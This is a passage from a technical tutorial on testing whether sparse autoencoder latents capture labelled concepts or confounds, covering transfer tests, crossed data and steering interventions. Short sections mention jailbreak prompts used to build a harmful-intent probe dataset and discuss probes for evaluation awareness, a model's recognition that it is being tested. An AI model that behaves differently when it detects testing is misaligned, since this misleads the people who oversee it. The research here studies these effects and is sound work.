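The shift is the same for all examples, so it doesn't affect an AUROC computed from pre-threshold values, but it can determine whether the latent is active at all. A large change in how often the latent is active on general text is a sign of this problem. Removal can also activate a latent whose encoder has a negative cosine with $u$, so a latent that was inactive on the original examples but active on the edited ones is suspect.

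A small edit to the activations can leave a latent below its threshold on every input. On independent data, after the labelled direction is removed, the concept latent has an AUROC of 0.875 before the threshold. A ReLU with no bias sets the negative values to zero, which lowers the AUROC to 0.75. With a bias of −0.5, the latent still detects the concept perfectly in the original activations, but after removal it is never active and its AUROC is 0.5. Reporting the AUROC before and after the threshold, along with how often the latent is active, shows how much the threshold contributes to the drop.

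If the researcher fits the removal on the test data, the concept latent will almost certainly fail the test. Recomputing the mean difference on the independent data gives $a$, and removing $a$ leaves no signal for the latent. A class-mean difference of exactly zero on the test set is a sign of this mistake. For the same reason, He and colleagues warn against checking an eraser with a probe on the data used to fit the eraser, where LEACE guarantees an AUROC of 0.5.

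The opposite error is to credit the latent with a success that comes from a second confound. Suppose the positives in the labelled set are also all long and the negatives all short, so that the labelled direction is $(a + f + l)/\sqrt{3}$, where $l$ is a direction for length. The researcher builds test data in which the format varies independently but length still follows the concept. After removal, the concept latent and the length latent both have the value $(A - F)/3$ before their thresholds, and both have an AUROC of 0.875. Once length varies independently too, the concept latent's AUROC rises to 0.97 and the length latent's drops to 0.28.

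### Reading a pass or a fail

A latent passes the test if its score stays clearly above chance on data that break the known confounds. If it passes, it is probably not the same variable as the labelled direction, provided that the labelled direction was estimated precisely enough. If it fails, the two may be the same variable, but the test doesn't establish this, because a silenced latent also fails, and so does almost any latent when the researcher subtracts the mean difference and tests on data like the labelled set.

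A latent must pass this test to count as novel, but it may pass because of a confound that nobody has thought to vary. Failing on suitable data is strong evidence that the latent adds little, but if the confound still holds in the data, failing is no evidence either way.

This test is least useful for corroboration. When the concept latent scores 0.875 without the labelled direction, that direction is not purely the concept, which is closer to a criticism of the direction than to support for it. A failed test shows only that the latent and the direction overlap, and using the labels to search for the latent would tend to produce that overlap anyway.

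Passing this test does not make a circular selection valid. The best of 16,384 noise latents has an AUROC of about 0.65 on the 100 positives and 100 negatives used to choose it. If the researcher fits the labelled direction on other examples, the noise latent's encoder will usually be nearly orthogonal to that direction, so removing the direction will barely change the latent's AUROC. Testing on new examples would reveal that this latent is noise, but it cannot make a selection independent of the labels used to make it.

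## Testing the feature on data that played no part in its selection

Scoring a latent on new examples from the same sources removes selection noise but not confounds, so the format latent in the running example still has an AUROC of 1.0. A transfer test keeps the latent and the labelled direction fixed and uses data in which the confounds they may share no longer correlate with the label.

### What to change

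The table lists six changes, roughly in order of how much they alter.

| What changes | Shared confound it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, from the same sources | None (it removes selection noise) | Anything that distinguishes the sources, such as format |
| Templates | Wording or layout peculiar to the old templates | Topic, length and whatever else the new templates keep |
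| Domain or language | Topic and vocabulary | Layout, length and tone, which often survive translation |
| Definition of the label | Habits of one group of annotators, or quirks of one labelling rule | Properties of the texts that both definitions follow |
| Dictionary | Mixtures peculiar to one SAE's training data or seed | Confounds in the test texts, and correlations in both SAEs' training data |
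| Model | Quirks of one network | Confounds in the test texts, because both models read the same words |

Switching to a new dictionary or a new model does not change the texts. If the format latent scores 1.0 in one model, a format latent in another model will probably score 1.0 on the same prompts, so these two changes are most useful when combined with new data.

Tests that use a second SAE also require the researcher to decide which new latent corresponds to the old one. If she uses the labels to find it, she repeats the original selection. She can instead run both SAEs on general text and take the new latent whose activity correlates best with that of the old one. This also works between different models, where a cosine between decoder directions would be meaningless, but she has to compare activity word by word because the models may split words into tokens differently. SAEs trained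 with different seeds share only some of their latents, so a missing counterpart is weak evidence against the original.

One way to redefine the label is to base it on a different kind of evidence. For sycophancy, one label might come from people who rate replies for flattery, and another from whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A latent that predicts both is less likely to depend on the raters' habits. But a lower score on the new labels may be due to problems with those labels, as it was for the helix probe scored against SwissProt's incomplete annotations.

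Before SAEs became popular, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) reported the effect of changing the domain. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT could suggest one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. The paper attributes this partly to common text collections covering only narrow parts of the language, and it recommends testing hypotheses on several datasets. Naming an SAE latent from its top passages in a single corpus risks the same mistake.

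### Crossing the concept with the confound

New templates or a new domain remove a confound only by luck. In crossed data, the researcher makes the concept and the confound vary independently. In the running example, she writes four versions of each topic, with and without the concept in both question-and-answer format and prose, so that the four groups are equal in size. If a language model does the rewriting, it should rewrite all four versions, or its style could become a new confound. Someone who doesn't know the intended labels should check that changing the format hasn't changed whether the concept is present. Three confounds would require 16 groups, so it is easier to set each confound by a separate coin flip for every text.

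An AUROC compares every positive with every negative. In the crossed data these pairs are of four equally common types:

| Positives against negatives | Concept latent | Format latent | Labelled direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer against prose | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both question-and-answer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Both prose | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Prose against question-and-answer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
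| All pairs | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The concept latent, the format latent and the labelled direction were all perfect on the labelled set because it contains only the pairs in the top row. The labelled direction, $(a + f)/\sqrt{2}$, gives a prose positive and a question-and-answer negative the same score, so it is at chance on those pairs. Its overall score of 0.875 could easily be mistaken for a good result on harder data, which is a reason to report the four types separately.

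Partial crossing is not enough here either. If the format still matches the label in 90% of each class, the format latent has an AUROC of 0.9 and the labelled direction 0.995.

Even an AUROC of 1.0 on perfectly crossed data does not rule out a confound. Suppose the format had matched the label in only 75% of each class in the labelled set. The mean difference would be $a + 0.5f$. The lowest-scoring positives, those in prose, would score 1, and the highest-scoring negatives, those in question-and-answer format, would score 0.5, so every positive would still outrank every negative. The average scores of the four groups would show the confound, because they would rise by 1 with the concept and by 0.5 with the format. The concept latent's average scores rise by 1 with the concept and do not change with the format.

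A 75% match corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between concept and format, about the level at which methods began to fail in a controlled experiment. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate 382,884 sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They varied the correlation between pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, in the data they used to train SAEs and probes. They did not change the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The main score was the correlation between each concept and the latent (or probe) that tracked it best, on 1,007 test sentences.

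Probes did best by a wide margin. Their scores, like those of most of the SAEs, stayed roughly the same up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined. One contrastive type of SAE kept its score until the correlation reached 1.0, where no method can separate two concepts without further assumptions. In theory, two examples in which the concepts do not vary together are enough to separate them, but in these experiments most methods needed many more.

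The grammar is much simpler than natural text, so the threshold of 0.5 may not apply elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues also found that individual latents mostly responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Probes kept improving until they used at least ten latents. Steering with one of these latents often affected several concepts, so the fact that a latent responded to only one concept was poor evidence that steering with it would affect only that concept.

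### The transfer matrix

Results from several datasets are clearest in a matrix. Each row is a labelled direction or a latent, listed with the data it came from, and each column is a test set. When a row and a column use the same source, the test examples should be held out from both training and selection.

The matrix below uses three versions of the running example. In the matched set, the positives are questions and answers and the negatives are prose. The reversed set swaps these formats. The crossed set has all four combinations of label and format.

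| Direction and its source | Tested on matched | Tested on reversed | Tested on crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled direction from matched | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Labelled direction from reversed | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| Labelled direction from crossed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Concept latent, chosen on matched | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Format latent, chosen on matched | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

If a latent and a labelled direction both do worse on the same test sets, they probably share a confound. The format latent and the labelled direction from the matched set show this pattern, as one would expect when a researcher has used a confounded direction to choose a latent. A latent unrelated to the label would score 0.5. A score far below that, such as the format latent's 0.0 on the reversed set, means that something the latent tracks now occurs with the opposite label.

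If only the labelled direction does worse, the latent is the better detector. In the matrix, the concept latent scores 1.0 everywhere, but the labelled direction from the same data does not. As in the residual test, this counts against the labelled direction, which the latent was supposed to confirm. If only the latent does worse, the concept may be spread over several latents, or the latent may cover only part of it.

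Transfer can also be one-way. The labelled direction from the crossed set is perfect on the matched set, but the one from the matched set is not perfect on the crossed set. In real data, this asymmetry suggests that one dataset contains a confound that the other varies. When every score in a column is low, including the score for the direction computed from that column's own source, it is more likely that the labels are poor or that no linear detector can pick out the concept in that dataset.

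The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when positives and negatives shift equally. A new domain might raise every score above the original threshold, leaving the AUROC at 1.0 and the accuracy at 50%. A researcher who plans to use the latent as a detector should report both metrics for every test set, since picking the most favourable set would be another selection.

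### Words and layout that stand in for the concept

The confound can be as small as a single word. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for latents that predict when the language model GPT-2 small will make a mistake. The model had to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and it failed on 61 of 300 prompts. Among the SAE's 24,576 latents, latent 17,491 had the largest standardised difference between failures and successes ($d$ = 2.93, where 0.8 counts as large). An automatic description linked it to cryptographic keys.

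The latent was active almost only when the object changing hands was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, and on only 19 of the other 255. Predicting failure whenever the word "keys" appears would give an AUROC of 0.838 on these prompts. The latent's cross-validated AUROC was 0.839, so it predicted failure essentially no better than a word search would have.

When Moghadasi and Ghaderi left out the keys prompts, the number of latents significantly associated with failure fell from 146 to 5, and the largest effect fell to about 1.40. Some of the drop in the count is due to lower statistical power, since only 19 failures remained. They also repeated the analysis with five random seeds, each generating a different sample of 300 prompts. GPT-2 small failed on at least 75% of the keys prompts every time, but latent 17,491 ranked first only in the original sample.

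Three other latents took the place of latent 17,491, and their effects in the original sample had been nearly as large, at 2.78 to 2.90. They probably respond to the same prompts, which would make their order close to arbitrary. Ablating latent 17,491 also failed to help GPT-2 small, whose accuracy on the keys prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. There is good evidence that the word affects the model, but not that this latent explains the effect.

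A more general concept can have several such cues. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied latents that are more active on worked reasoning than on ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they kept the 100 latents with the largest difference. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the tokens that activated each latent most strongly. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the latents became more active.

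These percentages include small effects. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, 23 of the 100 latents had a large response, 6 a medium one and 16 a small one. Ma and colleagues also classified each latent by its strongest response across several ways of inserting tokens, which raises the share that counts as responsive. Still, a latent that reacts strongly to a few inserted words is a poor candidate for a reasoning feature.

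Ma and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to find counterexamples for 248 of the latents that did not respond. For each latent, the model had up to ten rounds to write ordinary text that activated it and to paraphrase reasoning so that it stopped activating. The model succeeded at both for every latent. This is a demanding test, and an undisputed feature might fail it too. Running the same search on latents for simple, well-understood concepts would show how often that happens. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by this kind of contrast, and leave open whether reasoning is spread over many latents.

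Their theoretical argument explains why an SAE may favour the cue. Suppose a reasoning activation is

$$h = s\,q + g$$

where $q$ is the direction of a cue that recurs in most reasoning, $s$ is its strength, and $g$ is everything else about the reasoning, spread evenly over $m$ other directions. Suppose also that the dictionary has one latent for each direction, all at right angles. With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$, the best value for each latent is its coordinate moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or exactly zero if the coordinate is smaller than that.

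Suppose the cue has a strength of 1, $g$ has an average squared length of 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The cue's latent keeps a value of 0.9. If $g$ is spread over 100 directions, each coordinate is typically about 0.1, and about 15% of the squared length survives. With 900 directions, about 0.04% survives. Ma and colleagues prove that the average surviving squared length shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. They analyse an idealised dictionary, not a trained one, so the theorem gives a reason to expect the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

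The cue can also be the overall shape of the text. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected solutions that a model wrote during reinforcement learning, which gives each solution a numerical reward. They trained an SAE on activations from 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions, and kept the latents that distinguished the two groups. On a measure of cluster separation with a maximum of 1, the groups scored 0.79 with only those latents and 0.005 with all 16,384.

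Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the reward mostly distinguished complete solutions from incomplete ones, which is a reason not to call these latents features for good reasoning. The final answer was in a box in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the others, and this difference alone gives an AUROC of 0.65. A classifier based only on the words and short phrases in the solutions reached an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out text.

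They then tried another dictionary, a public SAE trained on ordinary text. None of its latents met their selection threshold, and the 50 that differed most between the groups gave a separation of only 0.02. They infer that the 0.79 came from training and selecting on the same data. That is plausible, but the public SAE had a different training recipe as well as different data. As they point out, the missing control is an SAE trained in the same way on unfiltered solutions. The low separation also doesn't prove that the public SAE has no latent for boxed answers, because a latent can predict a label fairly well without forming clean clusters.

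### When the labelled direction transfers better

So far the labelled direction has been the less reliable of the two, but it was the more reliable in a well-known comparison from Google DeepMind. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected a probe that uses only a few SAE latents to transfer better than a dense probe, because a dense probe can use every coordinate of the activation and so has more ways to learn a confound.

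They partly crossed harmful intent with harmful-sounding text in their data. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They also paired harmful-sounding texts with harmless instructions, such as one asking only how many words the text contained. The training data had four jailbreaks and two harmless instructions. The transfer set had two other jailbreaks, two other harmless instructions and prompts from different sources. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 transfer examples.

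The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the transfer set. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the transfer set. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe.

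Part of the reason was that the SAE lost relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained another dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions. With the original SAE, this probe scored 0.0018 below the ordinary dense probe on new examples similar to its training data, and 0.048 below it on the transfer set. A test on similar data alone would have barely revealed the loss.

SAEs did help to prepare the data. In an early version, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a latent that responded to question marks was among those that best separated the two classes. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences, and they acknowledge that this gave the dense probe cleaner data than it would otherwise have had. The SAE may not have been needed even for this, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without SAEs could also identify spurious correlations.

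No single latent performed the same as the labelled direction, which is strong evidence that the direction is not identical to any one of them. The result is weaker evidence about whether the latents are real features of the model. Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, the SAE may have learned those concepts badly or missed some, or its latents may represent confounds just as well as they represent the concept.

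### Controlled rediscovery

Another way to keep labels out of a dictionary is to train it first and then check which known concepts it contains. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, call this controlled rediscovery. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on a vision model's activations for one collection of photographs, then tested them on ADE20K, a separate collection in which annotators had outlined objects such as people and toilets.

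For each class of object, they found the latent that predicted it best and measured that latent's average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. The best latent reached at least 0.3 for 26% of the classes, compared with 8% for principal components and 3% for $k$-means clusters. A better SAE design raised the share to 58%. The number of candidates cannot fully explain the latents' advantage, because there were as many clusters as latents, although there were only a few hundred principal components.

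Beattie and colleagues used labels from ADE20K's training images to choose the SAE and the latent for each class, then used labels from its validation images to score them. Keeping the two sets separate avoids inflated scores. The results show that the dictionary contains latents for many known concepts, but not that anyone could have found those latents without labels, which corroboration would require.

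A second experiment comes closer to discovery because it used one kind of label for ranking and another for checking. Some subspecies of the butterfly *Heliconius erato* look almost identical to subspecies of *Heliconius melpomene*, and biologists tell them apart by small details of the wings. Beattie and colleagues ranked latents by how well they separated the two species. A specialist on the team then judged whether the top five latents for each of three pairs of subspecies matched known details. The top latent matched for all three pairs, as did 60 to 100% of the top five. For one latent, the highest-ranked image of *melpomene* turned out to be a mislabelled *erato*, an error in the same labels used to rank the latents. Mixing in randomly chosen latents without telling the specialist would have made the judgements more convincing.

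Rediscovery is less informative about rare concepts. In a third experiment, on fish, body parts that covered more of the images were easier to recover.

### Narrow features that fail to transfer

Some researchers object that a failed transfer test is weak evidence about whether a latent is real. Sam Marks, one of the developers of SHIFT, argued in a discussion of the DeepMind results that even a perfect dictionary might not help sparse probes transfer better than dense ones. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, a question that isn't specific to SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, because detecting harmful intent matters in practice.

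Another commenter imagined a latent for "schmarmful intent", a concept the model really uses, which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmarks define it. With balanced classes, the two concepts disagree on 1% of examples, so an on/off latent for schmarmful intent would have an AUROC of about 0.99 for harmful intent. If difficult cases raised disagreement to 20% in a transfer set, its AUROC would drop to about 0.80. The latent would be worse at detecting harmful intent, which is what the researcher cares about, but it might be better for predicting what the model will do.

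The objection supports the claim that the model has a certain feature, but not the claim that the feature is the labelled concept. The pattern of errors can help distinguish a narrow feature from a confound. Suppose that, on a balanced transfer set, one latent is active on 40% of the positives and none of the negatives, while another is active on 70% of the positives and 30% of the negatives. Both have an AUROC of 0.7. The first has a precision of 100%, which is what we would expect if feature splitting had left it with only part of the concept. The second has a precision of 70%, and its false positives may show what it responds to. High precision is evidence against a suspected confound only if the negatives include texts with that confound.

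### Confounds that transfer too

Conversely, a latent or a labelled direction may transfer well because every dataset contains the same confound. This could happen in studies of evaluation awareness, meaning a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Researchers often train linear probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary requests, then test the probes on other datasets. But benchmark questions also tend to share a format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, points out that existing datasets rarely vary format independently of whether a prompt comes from a benchmark, so a probe could transfer between them by detecting format alone.

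Devbunova tested this with rewritten prompts and a crossed dataset, in which whether a prompt is an evaluation varies separately from its format. Probes failed to generalise to prompts in the other format, so earlier success across datasets was weak evidence that the probes detected models' recognition of tests. The result does not show that models cannot recognise tests, and Devbunova does not claim that it does.

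Comparing a probe with classifiers that use simple cues is a partial safeguard. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computed mean differences from six datasets at each of 80 layers, which gave 480 directions, and kept the best one for each dataset. It compared the chosen directions with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions. If the chosen directions do much better than those classifiers, length or special tokens alone cannot explain the result, but other formatting differences still could.

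Matched pairs control for more cues at once. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same task, style, length and topic, and differed only in wording that suggested a test or ordinary use. The probe is therefore unlikely to have learned length or layout, although it may have learned to recognise explicit mentions of a test. None of the pairs came from the four datasets used to evaluate the probe. One of those datasets, WildChat, contains real user conversations, while the other three are benchmarks, so comparing WildChat with the others would reintroduce the format confound during testing. Rewriting some conversations as benchmark questions and some benchmark questions as casual requests would remove it.

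## Testing whether the two directions act separately on the model

A latent that predicts the concept on crossed data may still have no effect on the model's output, because activations contain information that later layers never use. In the amnesic probing experiments, for example, probes could detect the start of a phrase, but removing that information did not harm BERT's word predictions. To test whether the latent and the labelled direction affect the output, and whether they do so separately, the researcher has to change the activations and run the remaining layers.

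The running example needs an output for this. Suppose the model produces a quantity, such as the log-probability of a particular reply, that depends on the activation as

$$y = 3\,(f \cdot x)$$

The output rises by 3 for each unit along the format direction $f$ and doesn't change along the concept direction $a$. In the labelled set, the concept and the format always occur together, so the output is 3 for every positive and 0 for every negative. The concept latent therefore predicts the output perfectly on this set, even though a step along $a$ has no effect. A unit step along the labelled direction, $u = (a + f)/\sqrt{2}$, raises the output by 2.12, but only through its component along $f$, the confound.

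### Splitting each direction in two

The intervention test separates what the latent shares with the labelled direction from what it does not. Scale the latent's decoder direction $f_j$ to length one, and let $c$ be its cosine with $u$. Each direction then splits into a part along the other and a part at right angles to it:

$$f_j = c\,u + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\;r, \qquad u = c\,f_j + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\;s$$

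Here $r$ and $s$ have length one, $r$ is orthogonal to $u$, and $s$ is orthogonal to $f_j$. The researcher then takes these steps:

1. Fix the latent, the labelled direction, the layer and the size of the step, using other data.
2. Steer with $f_j$, $u$, $r$ and $s$ on held-out prompts, with the same step size for all four.
3. Compute $r$ for about 100 random latents and steer with those too.
4. Compare the changes in the output prompt by prompt.

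In the running example, the test gives these results:

| Unit step along | Vector | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled direction | $(a + f)/\sqrt{2}$ | 2.12 |
| Concept latent | $a$ | 0 |
| Labelled direction without the concept latent ($s$) | $f$ | 3 |
| Concept latent without the labelled direction ($r$) | $(a - f)/\sqrt{2}$ | −2.12 |
| Format latent | $f$ | 3 |
| Labelled direction without the format latent ($s$) | $a$ | 0 |
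| Format latent without the labelled direction ($r$) | $(f - a)/\sqrt{2}$ | 2.12 |

Splitting the labelled direction gives the clearest answer. It steers better without the concept latent's direction and not at all without the format latent's.

The result of splitting the concept latent is easier to misread. Its orthogonal part changes the output by −2.12, which could look like the latent's own effect, but removing $u$ from $a$ leaves a vector that contains $-f$. For small steps, the latent's effect is the sum of its two parts' effects, weighted by $c$ and $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. These contributions are 1.5 and −1.5, so they cancel. The researcher should therefore always report the effect of the whole latent alongside the effects of its parts.

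Random latents are a control for $r$ only, because the part along $u$ is the same vector for every latent after rescaling, apart from its sign. The random latents should disturb unrelated text about as much as the chosen latent does. Matching on simple geometry is not enough. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) proves that two steps with equal length and an equal component along a reference direction can have different effects. In the running example, $a + f$ and $a - f$ have the same length and the same component along $a$, but one raises the output by 3 and the other lowers it by 3.

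The same split works for ablation if the researcher subtracts only the part of the latent's contribution $z_j f_j$ along $u$ or only the part along $r$. For this test, the random latents must be active about as often and as strongly as the chosen one on the test prompts, since ablating an inactive latent does nothing. Chanin and colleagues ran a version of this test on their latent for the word "short" and found that the latent acted through the part it shared with the probe.

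### What activation-based scores leave open

Guo, Li and Chen prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) that scores computed from activations and outputs on ordinary prompts do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. The proof adds to the output a term that is zero on every observed activation. In the running example, the labelled set contains only the activations 0 and $a + f$. The outputs $3(f \cdot x)$ and $3(a \cdot x)$ agree on both activations, so every correlation, class-mean difference and probe coefficient is the same for both outputs. But a unit step along $a$ leaves the first output unchanged and changes the second by 3. Adding $t\,(a - f) \cdot x$ to either output, for any number $t$, also leaves the observed values unchanged but changes the effect of that step by $t$, so the effect could be any number.

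This argument applies only to steps that leave the space spanned by differences between observed activations. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, nearly all of each steering step lay outside that space. But they analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, and the differences between eleven activations can span at most ten of the thousands of dimensions. With enough varied prompts, the differences could span the whole activation space, and the argument would no longer apply.

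A researcher who has the model can also compute the missing information directly. The gradient $\nabla y$ describes how the output responds to small changes in each coordinate of the activation. For an intervention that changes the activation by $\Delta$, Guo and colleagues define the attribution as

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}[\Delta \cdot \nabla y]$$

where the average is over prompts. They compare it with the change a probe implies, which is the slope of a line fitted to the output against the latent's score, multiplied by the average change in that score. The gap between the two is the sum of three terms. The table gives a toy case from the paper for each.

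| Source of the gap | Toy case | Probe implies | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is curved, so its slope between prompts differs from its slope at each prompt | Activations −1 and 1, output $x^3$, step of 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Coordinates that vary together in natural prompts do not move together in the intervention | Two coordinates that are always equal, output equal to the second, step of 1 along the first | 1 | 0 |
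| The change is largest on the prompts where the output is most sensitive | Activations 0 and 2, output $x^2/4$, activation set to zero | −0.5 | −1 |

The middle row is another example of the concept-and-format problem. A probe on the concept latent's score implies that a unit step along $a$ will raise the output by 3, but the step has no effect. The last row shows a weakness of gradients, which describe the effect of small changes, while an ablation can be a large change. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 1 on one prompt and 0 on the other, an average of 0.5, so the probe's estimate is correct and the attribution is twice as large as it should be.

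Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with one public SAE for each. Their eleven tasks included recalling capital cities, finding antonyms and subtracting numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and a separate 1,755 for the gradients and interventions. For latents selected by FDFI, a measure of feature importance, the median attribution was only 2.8 to 4.6% as large as the probe coefficient.

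Guo and colleagues then ablated single latents and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change. Gradients had the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases and probes in only 17 to 35%. Guessing would be right about half the time, but they counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and their probe read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change whenever the latent was inactive there. Probes on scores averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem, but still disagreed in sign with the attribution for 16 to 54% of the latents, depending on the model and the type of average. This disagreement rate is probably a fairer measure of how unreliable probes are for this purpose.

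For small steering steps, which typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, the attribution matched the measured effect almost exactly. A gradient is accurate at that scale almost by definition. When the steps were five times a latent's maximum activation, the attribution was off by more than half its size for most of the latents selected by FDFI. Gradients can therefore shortlist latents with little compute, but the effect of strong steering has to be measured by running it.

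The choice of score also affected which latents looked important. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.353. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. This example was picked after the main analysis, but a broader comparison on held-out prompts also found differences between scores. Sets of up to ten latents chosen by attribution had larger ablation effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task, and larger effects than sets chosen by class-mean difference in 24. Attribution's advantage over FDFI was too uncertain to establish. These comparisons measure only the size of the effect, and a large effect may not be the one the researcher wants.

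### Right angles and shared effects

Two orthogonal directions can have the same effect because later layers may map both to the same change in the output. If the output in the running example were $3(f \cdot x) + 3(h \cdot x)$, with $h$ orthogonal to $f$, a unit step along either direction would raise it by 3. A network with thousands of dimensions and a few measured outputs can have many such pairs, because many differences between steps don't affect those outputs. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found in real models that orthogonality alone does not make two directions independent under intervention.

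*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) uses steering vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. The largest cosine between any two vectors was 0.086, yet they affected overlapping behaviours, which the paper interprets as a single axis of agency. The cosines alone would have suggested five separate mechanisms.

Successful steering is also limited evidence of what a direction means. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models and five traits, and found that many geometrically distinct vectors changed behaviour in equivalent ways. It concludes that behaviour alone is not enough to show that a vector represents a particular concept. A latent and a labelled direction could therefore have the same effect on one output and still be different variables. Measuring their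 effects on several outputs makes such a coincidence less likely.

One vector can also combine a component that detects a concept with a separate component that changes the output. *Parasite Features* (2026) points out that a network can have a direction that changes the number of an output verb without distinguishing singular from plural inputs. In the running example, the labelled direction detects the concept on crossed data through $a$ and steers through $f$. Someone who tested detection and steering separately would find that it does both, and might conclude that the model uses the concept.

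*Parasite Features* proposes two conditions that should usually be enough for two directions to count as causally independent. The directions should correspond to unrelated features of the training data, and moving along one should not change the effect of moving along the other. A researcher can test the second condition by steering along both directions at once and checking whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. Suppose the output were $3(a \cdot x)(f \cdot x)$, with $a \cdot x$ and $f \cdot x$ both starting at zero. A unit step along $a$ or $f$ alone would not change the output, but taking both steps together would raise it by 3, so the directions would not be independent.

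### Circularity in steering experiments

Circular selection can also affect intervention experiments. As the earlier example with eight steering strengths showed, tuning the strength on the same prompts used to report the success rate inflates that rate. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 prompts each, but chose each latent's strength by repeated cross-validation, so that the responses used to choose a strength were not also used to score it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) selects the layer and then the strength on validation data, limits how much capability the model may lose, and fixes both choices before the held-out evaluation.

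Many studies use a language model as a judge to rate how well the steered text expresses the latent's label, which can introduce another bias. A judge given only this label can confirm it but cannot suggest a better one. Suppose a latent makes the model write in question-and-answer format, and half of these replies contain a compliment. A judge asked only about flattery would find it in half the replies, but its ratings would not show that all of them share the format. A better test shows the judge steered and unsteered texts in random order and asks which of several labels, including the suspected confounds, fits best.

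Averages can also hide prompts on which steering does nothing or has the opposite effect. If steering raises the number of successes from 40 to 50 out of 100 prompts, it may have turned 10 failures into successes and changed nothing else, or it may have turned 30 failures into successes and 20 successes into failures. Similarly, ablating a latent that is active on 5% of prompts and changes the output by 2 on those prompts has the same average effect, 0.1, as ablating one that changes the output by 0.1 on every prompt.

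The researcher should report how many prompts' outcomes moved in the intended direction, how many moved the other way and how many didn't move. Before looking at the results, she should choose which known confounds, such as format, she will use to break down these counts. Running the unsteered model twice shows how many outcomes change by chance.

The labelled examples can give some warning that steering will have uneven effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computes the difference between the activations in each pair of training examples and checks how well these differences align with the steering vector. Steering worked better when they aligned well. But similarity between individual prompts may be a poor guide to how steering affects them. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), prompts with similar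 difference vectors did not tend to need similar steering strengths for the concept to appear (correlation −0.034).

### Which latents enter the comparison with simple baselines

*AxBench* found that SAEs steer worse than simple baselines. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this depends heavily on how researchers choose and label the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen used the tags that people attach to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and matched each tag with the latents whose activity best predicted it. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, did in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

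Better latents are only part of the explanation. The LoRA score comes from *AxBench*'s own concepts and labels, and short tags seem to be easier targets, since prompting also improved with them. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating, the only part of the score that uses the label. This is a good argument that their latents matched their labels better than the earlier ones did, but it doesn't show how LoRA would have scored on the same tags.

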